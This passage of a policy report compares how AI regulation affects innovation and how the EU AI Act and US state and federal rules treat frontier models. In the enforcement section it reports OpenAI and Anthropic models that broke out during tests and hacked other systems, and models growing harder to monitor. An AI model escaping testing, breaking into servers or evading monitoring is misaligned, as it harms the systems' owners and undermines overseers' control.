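This is compatible with the investment studies, because they measure how much one law changed investment, while Bradford tries to explain a gap that already existed. Suppose Europe now has 20 start-up deals for every 100 in America. If the GDPR had caused the whole 26.1% relative fall, Europe would have had about 27 without it. The law would have done real damage, but it would account for only about 7 of the 80 deals separating Europe from America.

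Her four causes are also hard to separate, because Europe and America differ in all four. Europe's divided market is partly a regulatory problem, because companies there still face different national rules. Supporters of a single federal AI law could use that point to argue for preemption.

Bradford also thinks fear of losing innovation helps explain why American lawmakers have hesitated to regulate technology companies. This supports the view that officials sincerely believe in light-touch policy. But she adds that the industry has vigorously promoted the same fear, so sincere belief and industry influence may be hard to tell apart.

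### Direct evidence on AI rules

There seems to be very little research measuring how AI rules affect innovation. The state frontier laws are too recent to study, and economists would also lack a control group because developers release the same models in every state.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that regulation can encourage innovation, and cites a review of 58 international studies of environmental rules. A limit on pollution gives companies a reason to invent cleaner equipment, and the savings may outweigh the cost of complying. A safety law could similarly create a market for better ways to test AI models. That innovation would be useful, but it might not help anyone build more capable models, which matters most to people who worry about China.

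The same paper cites a mathematical model of competition between five powers, including the United States, the EU and China. In the model, minimal regulation never gives consumers the best result, and strict regulation becomes the best choice when foreign competition is intense. A model like this can show that a policy could work under certain assumptions, but not that it has worked.

### Who estimated the cost of state AI laws

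Business groups produced some of the figures used against state AI laws. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the Chamber's analysis of what comprehensive AI regulation would cost nationwide, with Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination as the example. Crenshaw cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of the law.

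Nobody can check that forecast against results, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The forecast is also weak evidence about frontier safety laws, which cover far fewer businesses.

The App Association (2025), a trade group for smaller software companies, instead cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the total cost of building an AI system covered by regulation. That percentage should fall as models become more expensive, because an auditor who checks a safety framework doesn't have ten times as much work when the developer uses ten times as many chips. Compliance for a frontier model that cost $1 billion should therefore cost less than the roughly $172 million that the percentage implies.

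The App Association calls the costs to small businesses "difficult-to-estimate", and one of its staff told S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

The American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* examines an official estimate of the cost of California's new privacy rules, which include cybersecurity assessments and a right to opt out of automated decisions. The state commissioned the estimate from economists at a consultancy and at California State University, who had less obvious reason than a trade group to favour a high figure. But the rules concern consumer data, so the estimate can't simply be applied to audits of frontier models.

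### What a $10 million duty would cost

A simple example shows why company size matters so much. Suppose audits and reports cost every covered developer $10 million a year, whatever its size, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose also that no developer would have done this work without the law, and that the law doesn't delay any releases.

| Developer's annual revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
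|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| $5 billion | $10 million | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |

The largest developer would probably pay more in practice, because it has more models to audit. Even if it paid ten times as much, the cost would be only 0.2% of its revenue.

For the smallest developer, 2% of revenue could be a serious burden. If it kept 10% of its revenue as profit, the $10 million would take a fifth of that profit. If it made no profit, it would have to raise the money from investors.

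The table leaves out the cost of delay, which could be much larger. Suppose a new model would bring the developer with $50 billion in revenue another $6 billion a year. Delaying its release by a month could cost $500 million in sales, or 50 times the cost of the audits and reports. The loss would be smaller if customers waited, and larger if they switched permanently to a competitor.

Besides paying an auditor, a company would need its engineers to take time to answer questions. Its trade secrets might leak, and it might abandon a promising project because it expected a regulator to object. However, part of the $10 million would pay for work that leading developers already do.

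### What carries over to frontier safety bills

Fixed costs hurt small businesses most, which probably explains much of the damage that the GDPR did to apps and young start-ups. Most frontier bills exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary against state AI laws, accepts that large technology companies can treat them as "a manageable cost of doing business". The heavier burden on small companies is a good reason to exempt start-ups, but it is a weak objection to a law that already exempts them.

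Start-ups could still feel the effects indirectly, because many of them build products on other companies' frontier models. They would lose time if a law delayed a model's release, and they might pay more if developers passed on the costs of compliance. Audits and incident reports would probably have little indirect effect, but licensing could have a large one.

The French study suggests that the thresholds themselves could discourage growth. Suppose a law imposes the same $10 million cost once revenue passes $500 million, and companies keep 20% of revenue as profit. A company just under the threshold would need $550 million in revenue before the additional profit covered the cost. A slow-growing company might decide to stay small. An AI developer that doubled its revenue every year would get from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so it would have little reason to stay below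 the threshold.

The evidence on investors also applies to AI, because uncertainty about enforcement can deter them from investing in any industry. Clear standards and deadlines should therefore do less damage than vague ones. This is an argument against a badly written safety law, but also against the informal control of 2026, because investors can face a lot of regulatory uncertainty without a new statute.

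None of these studies measured what happens when a government can block a company's main product. The evidence is therefore weakest for the strictest proposals, such as the MONITOR Act.

### The benefits that are harder to measure

Patents, apps and investments are easier to count than disasters that didn't happen. An app that secretly collected its users' locations counts as a loss to innovation when it disappears, even if its users are better off without it.

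Janßen and colleagues tried to compare costs with benefits. They estimated that the GDPR would eventually cost each user $28.74 a year in lost apps. Using other economists' figures for how much people value their privacy, they put the benefit of less intrusive apps at between $1.13 and $11.25. They were reluctant to judge from their results alone whether the law was a good idea. Aghion and colleagues left out the benefits of the French rules, such as greater trust between workers and managers.

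Some of the missing benefits could help AI innovation, since rules that prevent accidents may build public trust. But there is no good estimate of how much AI use would rise if the law required independent audits.

The value of preventing a catastrophe is even harder to estimate, but one can calculate how much a law would have to lower the risk to justify its cost. Suppose five developers each spent $10 million a year on audits and reports, or $50 million in total, and a disaster would cause $100 billion of damage. The law would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.95%. If the law also delayed useful products and cost the public another $2.5 billion a year, it would have to lower the chance by 2.55 points, which is impossible if the chance was only 1%.

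## How the European Union regulates the same models

Estimates of what a frontier safety law would cost American developers involve a lot of guesswork, but most of the largest developers already have to obey one in Europe. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, including American ones. EU officials have been able to fine them since August 2026, though by early December they had only asked the companies questions.

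### Rules for models and rules for uses

The Act regulates models separately from their uses. A company that sells software for screening job applicants must follow the rules for "high-risk" uses, whichever model the software runs on. The model's developer must follow the rules for general-purpose models.

CSIS reports that basic duties begin at 10^23 FLOP. Developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the material they used for training.

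A developer has more duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model could cause harm on a large scale. Officials presume that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection that compute thresholds miss small but dangerous models.

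The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft and hacking. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of the risks. Some, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, are familiar from American bills. Others include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

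### The Code of Practice

Generative AI was so new that EU legislators worded these duties broadly and left the details to a Code of Practice, which experts finished drafting in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the duties in some other way. By contrast, an American developer that stays out of the scheme in Order 14409 has nothing further to do.

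According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft also signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews (2026) called Meta the notable exception among leading Western developers. The signatures are weak evidence that these companies like the rules, because signing may be the easiest way to comply with a law that applies to them anyway.

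The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, but signatories of the Code must use an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find a qualified expert. CSIS reports that the industry thought this requirement went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for developers who can't find an expert could excuse many of them while qualified evaluators are scarce.

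The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. New York's law sets a deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than all but the two-day deadline.

### What the AI Office can do

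The duties for models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, could not punish anyone for the first year. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million. By comparison, the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

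Officials can also take a model off the market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The Act lets a developer release a model in Europe without waiting for approval, so it is not a licensing system. In this respect it is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the MONITOR Act.

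The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reported, some months before the office's powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders about the same weakness in November 2026. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

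### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

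The most important case so far concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it could compel them to answer (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Officials asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. They also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

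On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The Commission may have trouble proving that the companies broke the law. The Act exempts research, and the models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the Act goes that far. If the experts are right, the Act has much the same gap in its coverage of models before release as Order 14409. SB 53 is clearer, because it makes large developers report on the risks from models they use internally.

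The EU has far more explicit legal powers over frontier models than the US government, but American officials had more effect on releases in 2026. The June export controls took effect within hours, whereas European officials were still collecting evidence four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The European procedure gives a company a better chance to defend itself, but it would be too slow for an emergency unless officials skipped some of the early steps.

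### The simplification law

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act. The changes became law the following July. The main one delayed the rules for high-risk uses, while the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
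| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

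The National Law Review gives the old and new dates for stand-alone uses, and the law firm CMS gives the new date for products. Besides loosening the rules, the law expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement (last row), according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were slow to set up their systems, which made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their main contact for enforcement would be.

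EU legislators set dates for detailed rules before anyone had written the standards that companies needed to follow them, and then had to postpone the rules. This is evidence for the American argument that it is too early to regulate AI. The problem was less serious for frontier models, because the Code was ready before enforcement began.

### One model under both systems

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has never trained a larger one. That is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP at which the California and New York laws begin to apply. Like the larger model in earlier examples, this one is good at finding exploitable flaws in software. The company has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in Europe and the United States.

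| Step | European Union | State frontier laws | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans the training run | It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | No duty below 10^26 FLOP | No duty |
| It prepares for release | It must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and complete the documentation | No duty | It may offer officials up to 30 days' access if the model qualifies under Order 14409 |
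| It releases the model | It needs no approval | It needs no approval | It needs no approval, though officials might ask for a delay |
| The model breaks into another company's servers | It must report a serious breach within five days | No duty | The SI Force expects a prompt report, but no general frontier law requires one |
| Officials think the model is too dangerous | The AI Office can order changes, restrict the model or recall it | No power under these laws | The Commerce Department might try export controls |

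The company could therefore ignore every invitation in the American columns without breaking a frontier law, until officials used some other power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not have changed this, because its threshold was also 10^26 FLOP. If the company had used ten times as much computation, the California and New York laws would have required a safety framework and incident reports, and the difference between the US and EU systems would have been much smaller.

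Americans may still benefit from the European rules, because a company would probably test a model once and sell the same version in both markets. But it would send its reports to the AI Office, and American officials would have no automatic right to see them.

### Where the nine frameworks agree and differ

All nine frameworks that CSIS compared, including the safety chapter of the European Code, contain the four duties described earlier: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Most also protect whistleblowers.

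This agreement is less significant than it looks, because six of the nine are American state bills that borrowed from one another, one is Anthropic's own proposal, and another is the Seoul commitments, which companies helped to negotiate. The four duties are therefore close to the least that everyone involved could accept. CSIS doubts that they are enough, and cites a rating of companies' risk management in which the highest-rated developer scored 34%.

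The frameworks differ more over what they cover:

| Subject | American state bills | European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Usually above 10^26 FLOP, often with a revenue threshold | Basic duties from 10^23 FLOP, further duties from 10^25, and direct designation |
| Kinds of risk | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control; most add loss of control | These risks, plus large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights |
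| Severity of harm | Catastrophes, usually with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Serious incidents, including a single death or serious harm to the environment |

The difference in the last row is smaller than it looks, because the two definitions have different purposes. State bills define a catastrophe mainly to establish which risks developers should plan for, while the European definition of a serious incident determines what they must report after something goes wrong. A single death could require a report in Europe, but it wouldn't by itself make a model a systemic risk.

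The EU's law covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American proposals, but American legislators have proposed much stronger measures for the few models they wanted to regulate. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found California's SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

### Why the EU passed a law

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU already had a bill it could adapt, while members of Congress had to start a frontier bill from nothing. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. Negotiators then added rules for general-purpose models to the well-advanced proposal, and the EU enacted it in June 2024.

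Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce ordinary bills. The Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, and it has a large staff to draft them and guide them through negotiations. No institution in Congress has the job of getting an AI bill passed. National governments in the EU can usually approve a law if 15 of the 27 agree and they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU has no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and no president can veto the result.

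Governments can still block a proposal, and they nearly blocked the Act's binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed these rules and suggested codes of conduct instead. The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, but a blocking minority needs at least four governments. If a fourth had joined and all four had held firm, the Act might have had no binding rules for these models.

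The EU based the AI Act largely on Article 114 of its main treaty, which lets it replace differing national rules that interfere with trade across Europe. Companies would have found it expensive to follow 27 national AI laws, so European officials wrote a single law. The Act also limits member states' freedom to add their own restrictions, so in American terms it combines federal duties with preemption.

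Republican leaders in Washington had a similar worry about 50 state laws, but their first solution, the 2025 moratorium, came with no federal replacement. Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes common rules on health, safety or consumer protection. Congress has no comparable obligation when it overrides state law. The fear of conflicting local rules therefore doesn't by itself favour light or strict regulation.

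Under product-safety law, European companies are used to assessing the risks of toys, lifts and machinery before selling them, and EU officials applied a similar method to AI. This precedent explains the rules for high-risk uses better than those for general-purpose models, because developers can't fully predict how such models will be used. American regulators also require approval before companies can sell new drugs or aircraft, so the precedent doesn't sharply distinguish Europe from the United States.

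**Europe has fewer large developers.** Most frontier developers are American, so strict model rules put less of Europe's own economy at risk. France's resistance in 2023 fits this explanation, because the country had a promising developer in Mistral. The simplification law fits too, because the rules it delayed would have affected many European businesses that use AI, while the rules that kept their dates mainly affect a few large developers, most of them foreign. But the Code's timely completion explains this pattern of delays without any favouritism.

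### American pressure and European doubts

The Trump administration has repeatedly objected to European technology rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft Code. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American companies.

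The EU applied its rules for frontier models and began enforcing them despite American pressure. That pressure may have encouraged the delay for high-risk uses, but many European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 executives from firms including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year pause. The missing standards were also a real problem, so it is hard to tell how much difference the pressure made.

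According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that European leaders had failed to persuade Trump to support global AI rules. They hoped the midterm results would make an agreement more likely.

Some Europeans doubt that the Act is strong enough. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far the AI Office's powers extend. Regnier responded to such doubts by saying that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

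### What the comparison can show about causes

The EU had a bill under way, a different system for making laws, a duty to protect consumers when it harmonised rules, a product-safety tradition and fewer large developers than the US. Any one of these differences, or any combination of them, could explain why the EU passed a law and Congress didn't, so the two outcomes alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

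European officials had no better way than Americans to measure how dangerous a model was, but they still passed a law, so scientific uncertainty can't fully explain why the United States didn't. Lobbying can't fully explain it either, because many of the same companies lobbied in both places. Either could still have mattered more in Washington, where a few opponents can stop a bill.

The European example can't test the argument about China in the same way. Europe was not leading in AI, so its politicians had less reason than US politicians to fear that a safety law would lose them the lead.

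California, a third case, is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, yet it passed a frontier safety law in 2025. This shows that a government can regulate large AI developers even when they are based in its territory. But California's law is milder than the EU's, and the governor vetoed a much stricter bill after heavy opposition from the industry. Local developers may have more influence over how strict a law is than over whether one passes. Because California shares so much else with the rest of the country, its example also makes federal procedure and national party politics look more important as explanations for the minimal federal rules.

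These cases aren't fully independent. According to CSIS, EU negotiators used the compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order as a benchmark but chose a lower figure. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The American debate that failed to produce a federal statute helped shape the EU's law, so the law can't show what Europeans would have done on their own.
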